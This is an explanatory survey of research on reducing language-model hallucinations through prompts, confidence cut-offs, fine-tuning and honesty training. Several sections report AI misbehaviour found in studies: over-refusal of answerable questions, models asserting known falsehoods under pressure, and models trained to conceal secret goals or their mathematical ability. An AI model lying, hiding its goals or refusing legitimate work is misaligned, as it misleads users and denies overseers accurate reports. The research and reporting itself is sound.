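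Abstention and the models' reported confidence both stayed almost flat across the whole range. At penalties of 10 or more on Humanity's Last Exam, the models' decisions to answer or abstain were consistent with their stated confidence in only 12% to 62% of cases, depending on the model. Even the higher figures are not necessarily a good sign, since a model that claimed 100% confidence in everything and answered everything would be perfectly consistent. Wang and colleagues also instructed the models to use their stated confidence when deciding whether to answer, but this made almost no difference.

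GPT-5 mini barely reacted to penalties in RiskEval, but the prompt that Zong and colleagues designed cut its coverage on PopQA from 97% to 56%. One difference is that their prompt gave 0.4 points for abstaining, while RiskEval gave none. When Zong and colleagues multiplied each point value by 100, one at a time, GPT-5 mini responded far more to the reward for abstaining than to the penalty or the reward for a right answer.

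A model that maximized its expected score would not behave like this. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 point and abstaining earns 0.4, the model should answer only when it is more than 70% sure. Raising the penalty for a wrong answer to 100 points should raise the required confidence above 99%, so the model should decline nearly every question.

In the wording Moon used, t is the reward for abstaining, and raising it changed little. Moon suggests that whether a prompt rewards abstention at all matters much more than how large the reward is. This would reconcile the flat penalties in RiskEval with the large shift in *I-CALM*, but it doesn't explain why the frontier models in the trial by Kalai and colleagues responded to t.

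### Better choices at the same coverage

*I-CALM* contains the best evidence that a prompt can improve a model's choice of which questions to decline. The prompt combines a request for a confidence score, the payoffs above and five short principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. Zong and colleagues compared it with the bare question, with permission to say "I don't know", and with a cut-off on stated confidence set to match coverage.

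| Model | Method | Coverage | Wrong, as a share of answers given | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Bare question | 97% | 53% | 0.04 |
| | "I don't know" permitted | 29% | 22% | 0.35 |
| | Cut-off on stated confidence | 56% | 32% | 0.48 |
| | I-CALM prompt | 56% | 36% | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Bare question | 99.9% | 44% | 0.00 |
| | "I don't know" permitted | 70% | 33% | 0.31 |
| | Cut-off on stated confidence | 71% | 33% | 0.33 |
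| | I-CALM prompt | 71% | 32% | 0.38 |
| Llama 3 8B | Bare question | 96% | 68% | 0.05 |
| | "I don't know" permitted | 0.2% | 12% | 0.01 |
| | Cut-off on stated confidence | 45% | 57% | 0.28 |
| | I-CALM prompt | 45% | 52% | 0.49 |

Zong and colleagues report that their prompt improved J by an average of 28.7% over the best method with the same coverage. J rose 78% for Llama and 16% for Gemini but fell 8% for GPT-5 mini. Llama's gain looks real because the share of right answers among those it chose to give rose from 43% to 49% at identical coverage, and that share doesn't depend on the forced guesses. Gemini's wrong answers fell by less than one percentage point, within the margin of error.

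For GPT-5 mini, the prompts seem mainly to have changed how often it abstained. Removing the payoffs raised coverage to 76% and the share of wrong answers to 43%. Removing the request for a confidence score cut coverage to 25% and the share of wrong answers to 26%. When Zong and colleagues plotted all the versions they tried, the points lay close to a single curve on which more abstention went with fewer errors. A developer can still use such prompts to pick a point on the curve, which is useful when wrong answers are harmful.

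Across five models and three sets of questions, J was highest under the full prompt in 14 of 15 combinations. However, the comparison did not hold coverage equal, so part of the gain may come from models declining more questions overall. That risk is clearer in the results for permission to say "I don't know". This kind of instruction left Gemini with 70% coverage but made Llama decline nearly everything, much as Moon's extra line did with other small models.

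### Abstention that comes from the wording

Prompts sometimes make models abstain on questions they can answer. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, call this "abstention inflation". They gave three models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) logic problems that asked whether a conclusion was true or false. Adding "Unknown" as a third option lowered accuracy by an average of 19.8 percentage points, and the models chose it 34.5% of the time. On multiple-choice questions with four answers, the same change had little effect.

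When Ling and colleagues replaced "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the models chose the random word almost as often as they had chosen "Unknown". One model wrote that it would pick "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty.

Ling and colleagues then removed the extra option and asked the declined questions again. The models got about 66% right, and they conclude that the models could answer but chose not to. This is only partly convincing, because guessing on a true/false question already gives 50%. If the models knew some answers and guessed the rest, they knew about a third. The models did tend to decline harder questions, since their accuracy on the full set without the extra option was about 79%.

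Logic problems also make "Unknown" ambiguous, because it can mean "I can't work this out" or "the premises don't determine the answer". The second is a substantive answer that can be wrong. When Ling and colleagues asked the models why they had abstained, their responses attributed this to the question rather than to their own ability in at least 94.6% of cases, which fits the second meaning. The result should therefore be applied cautiously to factual questions, where "I don't know" is less ambiguous.

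Cautious wording also makes models abstain more on factual questions, but they can still choose the right ones to decline. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question, then decide in a separate step whether to show the answer to a user. GPT-4o withheld 72% of its answers to a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA when the prompt urged caution, and 35% when it did not. The cautious prompt also included a false statement that some questions had no correct option, which gave any model that believed it another reason to abstain.

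Under both prompts, every model withheld wrong answers more often than right ones. With the cautious wording, the four models that answered without step-by-step reasoning had a J between 0.03 and 0.22, depending on the model and the questions. Their choice of which questions to decline was better than random, but often only slightly.

Kumaran also found that a model's stated confidence was a better predictor of whether it would later show or withhold an answer than of whether the answer was right. This is compatible with RiskEval's finding that decisions were out of line with stated confidence, because a model can withhold its least confident answers and still keep the same cut-off whatever the penalty. Kumaran measured whether models withheld the answers they were less confident in, while Wang and colleagues measured whether the cut-off moved with the penalty.

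### Putting the cut-off outside the model

If a model doesn't apply the threshold t itself, a developer can apply it in software. The model always answers, a second query produces a confidence score, and the program shows the answer only if the score exceeds t. Coverage then cannot rise as t rises. Whether the system declines the right questions depends on the quality of the score.

Wang and colleagues tried this with the confidence that models state in words. On Humanity's Last Exam, at penalties of 10 or more, the external cut-off improved the scores of all ten models they list. GPT-5 nano's average score, scaled for the penalty, rose from −0.69 to almost zero, and Gemini 3 Flash's rose from −0.52 to −0.17. Yet all ten models still scored below zero, the score for never answering. Each model was badly overconfident, with an average gap of at least 47 percentage points between its stated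 confidence and its accuracy.

The probability a model assigns to its chosen option may work better than its stated confidence. In Kumaran's four models without step-by-step reasoning, this probability was better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The advantage was not consistent in reasoning models, and many commercial services don't reveal these probabilities.

Moon used P(True), but the raw values were too high to serve as probabilities. At t = 0.75, a cut-off on raw P(True) did worse than never answering. Moon therefore recalibrated it by measuring, on questions with known answers, how often the answer was right at each level of P(True). The table compares the recalibrated score with the "I abstain" line on the same 500 questions. An abstention earns t points, a right answer 1 and a wrong answer 0, and the last three columns show the gain over never answering.

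| t | Line: coverage, accuracy on answered questions | Cut-off: coverage, accuracy on answered questions | Gain, line | Gain, cut-off | Gain, perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7%, 82% | 46%, 71% | 0.025 | 0.092 | 0.237 |
| 0.75 | 9%, 84% | 17%, 82% | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.119 |
| 0.9 | 8%, 81% | 4%, 89% | −0.005 | 0.001 | 0.047 |

The external cut-off was clearly better at t = 0.5, where it beat the line on all 12 checkpoints. At 0.75 the difference could be due to chance, and at 0.9 it was so small that regrading about three replies per checkpoint would erase it. The gain at 0.5 probably came from answering more questions rather than choosing them better. When Moon compared the two methods at equal coverage, P(True) was not clearly more accurate.

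These results also overstate how well the cut-off works, because Moon recalibrated P(True) on questions from the same two collections as the test. When Moon recalibrated it on TriviaQA alone and applied it to PopQA, the system answered 29% of questions at t = 0.75 and scored lower than both the "I abstain" line and a system that never answers. When Moon recalibrated it on PopQA and applied it to TriviaQA, the cut-off was too strict but still scored higher than the line at t = 0.5. A developer who calibrates on easy trivia could therefore release a system that, when users ask about obscure facts, does more harm than one that always says "I don't know", if the penalty for a wrong answer is three times the reward for a right one.

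## What does fine-tuning for factuality or abstention change?

Fine-tuning can make a model decline more questions and get better at choosing which ones to decline, but the result depends on the training method. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on Llama 3.1 8B without giving it any documents. Training the model to write "I don't know" cut the share of questions it answered from 85% to 53%, but its accuracy on those questions barely changed, at 37%. Reinforcement learning with a separate score for abstentions cut the share answered by a similar amount and raised accuracy on answered questions to 60%.

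Each step of fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights slightly, making some outputs more probable and others less. The change applies to every later question, without any instruction in the prompt. Developers can adjust all the weights or use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones.

### Training on refusals

Ordinary fine-tuning data contain an answer to every question, including questions the model can't answer. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, argue that this trains models to guess. Their method fits the training data to the model:

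1. The model answers every training question once.
2. The researchers separate the questions it got right from those it got wrong.
3. After each question they write the correct answer, then ask whether the model is sure that it answered accurately. They add "I am sure" if the model had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong.
4. They fine-tune the model on this text.

The loss is the average of −log P over the tokens in the answer and the statement of confidence, where P is the probability the model gives each token. The token "unsure" adds 2.3 to the sum if its probability is 0.1, but only 0.1 if its probability is 0.9. Training lowers the loss, so it makes "unsure" more probable after questions like those the model got wrong.

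The original method still trains the model to write answers it didn't know, which can cause new errors. Later versions, such as the one in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025), replace those answers with "I don't know".

Zhang and colleagues trained models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, then tested them on questions that contradicted common sense or contained invented concepts. The models refused 87% to 99% of these questions, compared with 2% to 28% before training, even though the prompt had allowed them to refuse. The tests contained only unanswerable questions, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%.

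A fairer test ranks a model's answers by confidence and scores how consistently the right ones come first. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the 13B model scored 52 with ordinary fine-tuning and 69 with R-Tuning. The 3B model's score rose only from 24 to 25. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the ability to refuse is "emergent", meaning it appears only in larger models.

Their evidence for this is weak. A score of 25 is about what random guessing would give with four options, so the 3B model probably had few known answers to separate from its guesses. On ParaRel, a set of factual questions on which all three models did well, the gain was 0.3 to 0.5 points at every size.

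### Training on pairs of answers

Refusal is a poor fit for long answers, which may contain twenty correct claims and two false ones. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, trained models to favor the more accurate of two answers instead:

1. Llama 1 7B wrote ten short biographies of each of 296 people.
2. GPT-3.5 split each biography into separate claims, and a smaller model checked them against Wikipedia. A biography's score was the share of its claims that Wikipedia supported.
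3. The researchers paired all the biographies of the same person, which gave up to 45 pairs per person, and marked the higher-scoring one in each pair as preferred.
4. They trained the model on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO).

For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, the DPO loss is

−log σ(β log[π(w)/π₀(w)] − β log[π(l)/π₀(l)])

Here π is the probability the model being trained assigns to an answer, and π₀ is the probability it assigned before this training. σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the loss discourages large changes. At the start both ratios are 1, so the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

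On biographies of people outside the training set, the method reduced Llama 2 7B's false claims to 2.0 per biography, from 5.2 with ordinary fine-tuning on the same task, and raised correct claims from 12.2 to 17.1. The standard chat version of Llama 2 made 19.0 correct claims and 6.4 false ones. Human reviewers confirmed the improvement in Llama 1, where the share of correct facts rose from 58% to 85%. The trained models also wrote in a less conversational style.

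Tian and colleagues also tried the method without Wikipedia. They turned each claim into a question, had a model answer it 20 times, and used the share of the most common answer as the score. This reduced Llama 2's false claims to 2.1, but also reduced its correct claims to 11.3. Training on the model's own confidence therefore seems mainly to have removed doubtful claims, while checking claims against Wikipedia also increased the number of correct ones.

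A preferred biography may still contain false claims, which DPO can make more probable along with the true ones. *Mask-DPO* (2025) addresses this by training only on the correct sentences in preferred answers and the incorrect ones in rejected answers.

Biographies are an easy case because accuracy is almost the only goal. General assistants must also write stories and give advice, and standard preference training often favors longer, more detailed answers, which leave more room for false claims. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 70B first identify which instructions needed a factual answer. For those, they trained it on its own answers instead of human ones and added pairs of answers ranked by accuracy. Compared with standard training, this raised the share of supported claims in biographies by 5.6 percentage points without making the model worse at following instructions.

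### Scoring abstentions separately

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each question and a grader scores them. Training then makes the answers that scored above average more probable and the others less probable. Whether the model learns to guess or abstain depends on how the grader scores abstentions.

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly:

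| Scoring | Expected reward for guessing | Reward for abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| Right +1, anything else −1 | 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 | −1 |
| Right +1, abstention 0, wrong −1 | 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 | 0 |

Guessing scores 0.6 points higher than abstaining under right/wrong scoring, but 0.4 points lower under three-way scoring. Three-way scoring deducts 1 point for a wrong answer, so answering is worthwhile only above 50% confidence.

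Wei and colleagues used three-way scoring with a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). For each group of answers to the same question, GRPO subtracts the mean reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Imagine twelve attempts at one question, with three right answers, seven wrong ones and two abstentions:

- Under right/wrong scoring, the adjusted scores are 1.73 for a right answer and −0.58 for both wrong answers and abstentions. Training discourages abstaining as much as it discourages errors.
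- Under three-way scoring, they are 1.57 for a right answer, 0.39 for an abstention and −0.78 for a wrong answer. Training encourages the model to abstain.

Three-way scoring would discourage abstention if right answers outnumbered wrong ones, because the mean reward would be above zero. Nobody therefore has to label in advance which questions the model can answer. However, the model must already abstain sometimes, since training can only reinforce responses it produces.

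Wei and colleagues trained each model on one set of questions, CRAG, and tested it on CRAG and three others. The table is calculated from the average results when the models answered without documents. The version of R-Tuning they tested used "I don't know" as the training answer whenever all 256 attempts at a question had failed.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: coverage | Accuracy on answered questions | Right, share of all | Qwen 2.5 7B: coverage | Accuracy on answered questions | Right, share of all |
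|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 38% | 32% | 84% | 27% | 23% |
| Correct answers only | 100% | 25% | 25% | 100% | 21% | 21% |
| R-Tuning | 53% | 37% | 20% | 21% | 46% | 10% |
| Right/wrong reward | 100% | 37% | 37% | 99% | 29% | 29% |
| Three-way reward | 52% | 60% | 31% | 32% | 59% | 19% |

The three-way reward gave both models the highest accuracy on answered questions, and Llama lost almost none of its right answers. With Qwen, R-Tuning led to slightly fewer wrong answers (11% of all questions, compared with 13%), but it removed more than half of the right ones. It also removed more than a third of Llama's. R-Tuning may still have helped Llama choose which questions to decline, because training only on correct answers made Llama much less accurate, and R-Tuning includes some of that training.

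Three-way scoring fixes the break-even confidence during training, so changing it later requires retraining. When Wei and colleagues raised the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0 and then to 0.5, the break-even confidence rose from 25% to 50% and then 75%. In tests on CRAG with documents, abstention rose from 15% to 24% and then 34%. These models adjusted to the training rewards much as they should, whereas the small models Moon tested mostly did not follow a confidence threshold stated in the prompt.

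Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining is best and that 0.5 causes too much abstention. But their main score gives no credit for abstaining. If an abstention is worth half a point to the user, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 scores higher, 51.6 to 49.2. Developers should therefore choose the reward according to how much harm a wrong answer would do.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

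A developer who doesn't know the right break-even point in advance can train the model to report its confidence and apply a cut-off later. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward was 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward simplifies to

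p² − (q − p)²

The average reward is highest when the model's reported confidence, q, equals its true chance of being right, p. That average is then p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. With a 30% chance of being right, reporting 30% earns 0.09 on average and reporting 90% earns −0.27.

If the reward measured only calibration, a model could get a perfect score by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. Under the combined reward, this earns 0, less than the 0.09 for an honest attempt. If a logarithmic penalty replaced the squared one, the honest attempt would earn −0.31 on average, and the deliberately wrong answer would again score higher.

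Damani and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B on 20,000 questions from a modified version of HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. On similar questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.03, compared with 0.37 after ordinary reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. Accuracy was almost the same, at 62% and 63%. Prompting the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning to analyze its uncertainty reduced the gap only slightly.

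On six other sets of questions, the gap was 0.40 before any training, 0.46 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.21 after training with the calibration reward. The model had learned something general about its own errors, but a developer who applied a 75% cut-off to unfamiliar questions could still show many answers that were much less than 75% likely to be right.

### Why does training on invented terms transfer weakly?

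Labeling the questions that each model gets wrong takes time, and the labels may not suit another model. Invented terms avoid this problem because no model can know anything about them. *HypoTermInstruct* (Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel) presents a training set of 31,487 responses to 11,151 questions that teaches models to admit uncertainty about terms that don't exist.

The HypoTermInstruct experiments used 400 LoRA runs on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B. Each model had 100 training configurations, and each configuration was run twice, once with ordinary instruction data and once with some of that data replaced by HypoTermInstruct. Repeating the comparison across so many configurations makes it unlikely that the results depend on one lucky choice of settings.

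| Test | Median change |
|---|---|
| Questions about invented terms | +1.36% to +26.46% |
| FActScore (share of supported claims in long answers) | +0.52% to +0.61% |
| MMLU | −0.26% to −0.31% |

The models' safety and instruction-following changed negligibly. The training clearly improved the behavior it targeted, but it barely reduced false claims elsewhere.

One likely reason is that the two tests require different abilities. A model has to detect an unfamiliar name to reject an invented term, but to write an accurate biography it has to identify which details it has learned about a person whose name may be very familiar. *HypoTermQA* (2024) describes how GPT-3.5 wrote the original questions by pairing invented terms with real ones. Examples like these could teach a model to spot unfamiliar names without teaching it which facts about real people it lacks.

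The form of the answer may also matter. When writing a biography, the model has to leave out individual claims, but when asked about an invented term, it has to doubt the whole subject. The training examples therefore differ more from FActScore than CRAG does from the other short-answer tests used by Wei and colleagues. Tian and colleagues trained directly on biographies and saw much larger gains on them.

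Training on targeted examples can have wider benefits in code completion. In *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains*, Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small coding models on 100,000 real pieces of missing code. On a test for invented methods, variables and other code errors, exact matches rose by 18.8 percentage points for a 7B model and 12.8 for a 3B model. The 7B model also improved on several general code-completion tests, but the 3B model became slightly worse at general completion. Every training example showed the correct output for the kind of task in the general tests, whereas an example about an invented term shows how to decline a question but contains no correct fact that the model could use elsewhere.

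### When teaching new facts causes hallucinations

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning a model on new facts can make it less accurate on questions it could already answer correctly. They tested Google's PaLM 2-S on each fact by asking the same question 170 times with different examples in the prompt, and called the fact "unknown" if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

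The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. As it learned them, its accuracy on other questions fell roughly in a straight line:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the number of known facts the model has learned to reproduce during fine-tuning, divided by the size of the training set, and U is the same ratio for unknown facts. If half the training facts are unknown and the model learns only the known half, the formula predicts an accuracy of 40.6%. If it learns both halves, the prediction falls to 36.4%.

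The damage was far greater in a model trained only on unknown facts for 50 passes through the data. Its accuracy on questions it had reliably answered before fine-tuning was 56%, compared with 96% when training stopped early.

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes two possible mechanisms from earlier research. The first is that a fine-tuned model responds to unfamiliar questions as it was trained to respond to unfamiliar examples, so it gives confident answers if those examples all had confident answers. The second is that newly learned names become more probable in unrelated contexts, where they may be wrong.

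The pilot study for FLAME found a similar problem with long answers. Lin and colleagues first had Llama 2 7B write biographies using retrieved documents, which made the biographies more accurate. They then trained the same model on these biographies to write without documents.

| Training method | Claims supported | Correct claims per biography | False claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.1% | 14.4 | 22.0 |
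| Copy its own biographies | 37.9% | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Copy biographies written with documents | 35.7% | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| Prefer the more accurate of its own biographies | 41.6% | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| Prefer biographies written with documents to its own | 23.5% | 12.7 | 34.9 |

The model trained on the most accurate text was the least accurate. It probably learned to include the kind of detail found in the documents, then invented such detail when it no longer had them.

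Gekhman and colleagues found two ways to reduce the problem. Stopping training after 5 to 10 passes through the training data avoided most of the harm, because the model had learned few of the unknown facts by then. Removing the unknown facts from the data also worked, and it made longer training much safer. Both remedies limit how much new information the model learns, so they don't help a developer who needs to add facts.

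Ordinary fine-tuning does not always increase errors. In *Small Updates, Big Doubts*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three small models for one pass on each of three sets of factual questions. With LoRA and two similar methods, accuracy rose by 0.1 to 6.1 percentage points. This fits the finding by Gekhman and colleagues that the harm comes mainly from long training.

Wrong answers also became easier to detect from an answer's probability or from whether repeated answers agreed. But the models may not have become better at recognizing their own errors. Hu and colleagues got mixed results when they tried to predict correctness from the models' internal activity, and they link the easier detection to answers of more uniform length.

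### When refusals spread to answerable questions

Training on refusals can also make models decline questions they could have answered. In *Know the Unknown*, Li, Tang and Yang (2024) tested Llama 2 7B Chat on questions paired with passages, some of which lacked the answer. Training the model to recognize those passages raised correct refusals from 58% to 84%, but accuracy on answerable questions fell from 79% to 52%. Further training on ordinary questions restored that accuracy to 77% but reduced correct refusals to 21%, well below the original 58%.

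Li and colleagues solved most of this problem with a second stage of training. They added instructions about, for example, the length or format of an answer, and trained the model to check that it had followed them all. Accuracy on answerable questions returned to 80%, and correct refusals rose to 93%. But in a different format, where the model had to answer first and then label the passage as sufficient or insufficient, it recognized only 66% of insufficient passages, compared with 84% after the first stage alone.

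Over-refusal can be much worse on an unfamiliar task. Wei and colleagues trained their models on the factual questions in CRAG, then tested them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. R-Tuning made the model decline 91% of the problems and cut its accuracy from 83% to 2%. The model trained with three-way rewards declined only 3% and got 85% right. The R-Tuning result shows that the habit of refusing can carry over to a new task without the ability to choose when to refuse, whereas Zhang and colleagues describe refusal as a general skill that carries over.

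Three-way rewards carry a different risk, which is that the model may learn to abstain on every question. Before training, Llama got 32% of the factual questions right and 53% wrong, for an average reward of −0.21. Always abstaining would earn 0, so a model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones would score better that way. Once it always abstains, every response in a group gets the same reward, so the adjusted scores are all zero and training no longer pushes the model to start answering again.

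The models that Wei and colleagues trained didn't collapse in this way, but one came close on hard questions. When given no documents, Qwen answered only 9% of questions on MuSiQue, where each answer takes several steps, and got about 40% of those right. Training on enough questions that the model can answer should reduce this risk. During training, abstention fell in groups with at least one right answer, which suggests that such questions counteract the pressure to abstain.

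## What does honesty training add?

Honesty training targets whether a model's answer matches what the model represents as true, whereas the training methods in the previous section depend on whether the answer is true. It can reduce guesses and known falsehoods, but it cannot correct an error that the model makes consistently. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, raised the average share of honest responses in five test settings from 27% to 52% with fine-tuning, and to 65% with fine-tuning plus a prompt. However, their tests covered lies, and most hallucinations are not lies.

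### Honest errors and known falsehoods

A statement is factual if it is true, and honest if it matches the model's belief. Researchers cannot observe a belief directly, so they usually infer it from the answer a model gives consistently to neutral questions. "Belief" here is shorthand for that consistent answer and doesn't imply that models believe things as people do.

A model can be honest and still be wrong. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) collected questions from Humanity's Last Exam that GPT-4.1 got wrong in all ten attempts, giving the same wrong answer at least 70% of the time. A model can also give an answer it knows enough to reject. Wang and colleagues found multiple-choice questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered correctly when they were worded neutrally but incorrectly when the user mentioned a harmful purpose, such as stealing a neighbor's Wi-Fi password.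 Claude had to pick an option, so it could not refuse.

Ordinary hallucinations mostly lie between these two cases:

| Type of false statement | Example | Can honesty training help? |
|---|---|---|
| Known falsehood | Claude's wrong answers to users with harmful aims | Yes, because the model answers correctly without the pressure |
| Slip | ChatGPT lists Hillary Clinton as born in New York but answers "Chicago" when asked | Yes, if the model checks the claim |
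| Guess | DeepSeek-V3 gives three different dates for Kalai's birthday | Partly: the model can learn to abstain, but not the right date |
| Consistent error | GPT-4.1's repeated wrong exam answers | No, because nothing in the model's own answers points to a mistake |

Wang and colleagues count both known falsehoods and slips as lies, since their definition requires no intent to deceive. A guess fits the definition less well, because a model that invents a birthday has no settled belief that the date is wrong. It is dishonest only in presenting the date as fact. Training against lies might therefore leave guessing unchanged.

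### Training a model to admit what it doesn't know

Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, aimed at guesses. Their method resembles R-Tuning, but it samples ten answers to each training question instead of one, which shows how often the model is right. They compared three ways of turning these samples into training data:

- "Absolute" treats a question as known if at least one of the ten answers is right. The model trains on a right answer to each known question and on a refusal for the rest.
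- "Confidence" uses the same cut-off but adds a statement such as "I'm about 90% confident" to the answers.
- "Multisample" trains on all ten attempts, after replacing each wrong answer with a refusal.

If a model gets a question right three times out of ten, Absolute trains it to answer. Multisample trains it on three right answers and seven refusals, which pushes the probability of refusing towards 70%. In the tests the model always chose the most probable next token, so after Multisample training it should usually have refused such a question.

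The researchers trained Llama 2 13B Chat on 8,000 TriviaQA questions, then tested it on other TriviaQA questions and on a separate dataset, Non-AmbigQA. The table compares the trained models with the original model under a prompt allowing it to say it couldn't answer. "Failed" questions are those that neither the original model nor the trained version answered correctly.

| Method | TriviaQA: failed questions declined | TriviaQA: known questions declined | Non-AmbigQA: failed questions declined | Non-AmbigQA: known questions declined |
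|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 34% | 13% | 20% | 5% |
| Absolute | 48% | 10% | 31% | 10% |
| Confidence, in words | 59% | 11% | 51% | 14% |
| Multisample | 68% | 16% | 65% | 24% |

On TriviaQA, Absolute declined more of the questions the model failed than the prompt did and fewer of those it knew, so it improved which questions the model declined as well as how many. The percentage of failed questions declined minus the percentage of known questions declined is roughly J, the measure of selection used earlier. On Non-AmbigQA, this difference was 0.15 for the prompt and 0.40 for Multisample, although Multisample also declined almost a quarter of the questions the model could answer.

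These labels depend on whether the model was correct, not on what it believed. Yang and colleagues assume that a wrong answer to a general-knowledge question is usually made up and rarely a false belief. When the answer is a false belief, training on the label teaches the model to express doubt about an answer it would give every time.

### Training a separate report

A model can also answer first and then report on its own answer. OpenAI's work on "confessions" (December 2025) trains models to write such a report and rewards it separately from the answer.

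The separate reward matters because graders miss errors. Suppose a model invents a reference and the grader doesn't notice. If one score covers both the answer and the report, admitting the invention lowers that score, so training rewards the model for denying it. If the report instead earns its own reward for accuracy and never affects the answer's score, admitting the invention doesn't reduce the model's reward. Separating the rewards also prevents a model from making an obvious mistake to earn credit for admitting it.

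A report gives the user or a program a reason to reject the answer, much as a cut-off on stated confidence does, but it does not remove the false statement.

Li and colleagues tested whether honest reports carry over to very different tasks. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges based on 385 school-level questions. In half the exchanges, the first answer was false. The user then asked whether the answer was true, and the training reply was always honest.

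The researchers then gave the model tasks lasting 20 to 150 turns, with a secret goal in the system prompt and an order not to reveal it. In one task, the model had to book conference visitors only on American Airlines flights, which cost much more. When asked about hidden goals, the original GPT-4.1 always denied having one. The fine-tuned model's replies scored 0.98 on a scale where 1 means no missed goals and no false alarms.

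The training worked mainly when the reports matched the model's belief. Li and colleagues repeated it with exam questions that GPT-4.1 consistently got wrong. The honesty mostly failed to carry over when they trained the model to correctly call its usual answer false, but it carried over much better when they trained the model to call that answer true. A model that reports its beliefs will therefore call its consistent errors true instead of exposing them.

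Part of the improvement may come from the model becoming less obedient, since it had to break an instruction to confess. After fine-tuning, it followed system instructions over conflicting user instructions 61% of the time, down from 72%. Li and colleagues think this drop in obedience probably contributed but was not the main cause.

### Measuring lies separately from errors

A test of honesty has to establish what the model believes before it can call a statement a lie. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, do this with 1,500 examples written to put pressure on a model. One casts the model as a campaign worker for Joe Biden who must tell a voter, in one word, whether he kept a promise on student debt. Each example has three steps:

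1. The model responds under pressure.
2. The researchers ask about the same fact neutrally, three times. For yes/no facts, they add two indirect questions. Consistent answers count as a belief.
3. They compare the response with the belief to measure honesty, and the belief with the truth to measure accuracy.

Among ten leading models of early 2025, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. When the researchers removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether it had just lied, it agreed with the benchmark's labels in 84% of cases. The model could therefore recognize most of these falsehoods.

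Larger training runs produced more accurate models but not more honest ones. Across 27 models, the rank correlation with training compute was 0.87 for accuracy and −0.60 for honesty. A benchmark that counts only true answers would not have shown this difference.

The negative correlation may exaggerate how much more readily larger models lie. The main honesty score is one minus the share of lies, and a model without a consistent belief cannot lie by this definition. Ren and colleagues found that larger models have consistent beliefs more often. If a small model has beliefs on 60% of the examples and a large one on 90%, and each lies in half of those cases, the small model scores 70% for honesty and the large one 55%, even though they lie equally readily when they have a belief.

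The result is also old for this field. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a blog post introducing a replication project, notes MASK results have been published for few newer models.

Some developers now report honesty and factual errors separately. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview has separate headings for factual hallucinations, false premises and MASK. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, the model was honest about false premises 80% of the time, versus 76% for Claude Opus 4.6. On a multilingual factual test, it was wrong on 12% of questions and unsure on 55%.

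Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often obeyed system prompts that told it to assert something it knew to be false, when it judged the claim to be fairly harmless. On factual questions without search, it also abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones, so its net score was only slightly lower.

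### Honesty prompts compared with honesty training

A one-line instruction to be honest reduces lying but leaves much of it in place. When Ren and colleagues added a request to respond "in a way that is honest and truthful" to the system prompt, honesty rose by 12.2 percentage points for Llama 2 7B and 8.8 for Llama 2 13B. Training that moved the models' internal activity towards the pattern produced by honest instructions raised honesty by 6.6 and 13.1 points respectively, so neither method was better for both models.

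Wang and colleagues made a broader comparison. They trained the model on honest responses to prompts that encouraged deception. For example, a system prompt told a car-repair adviser to play down serious faults. In some examples the model disclosed this instruction when the user asked about it, and in others it admitted that its earlier advice had been dishonest.

The tests used harmful questions, MASK and three models that the researchers had trained to conceal their mathematical ability, a secret instruction or a goal. Fine-tuning had its clearest advantage over prompting on the model with the hidden goal, where the honesty rate was 36% with fine-tuning and 10% with prompting.

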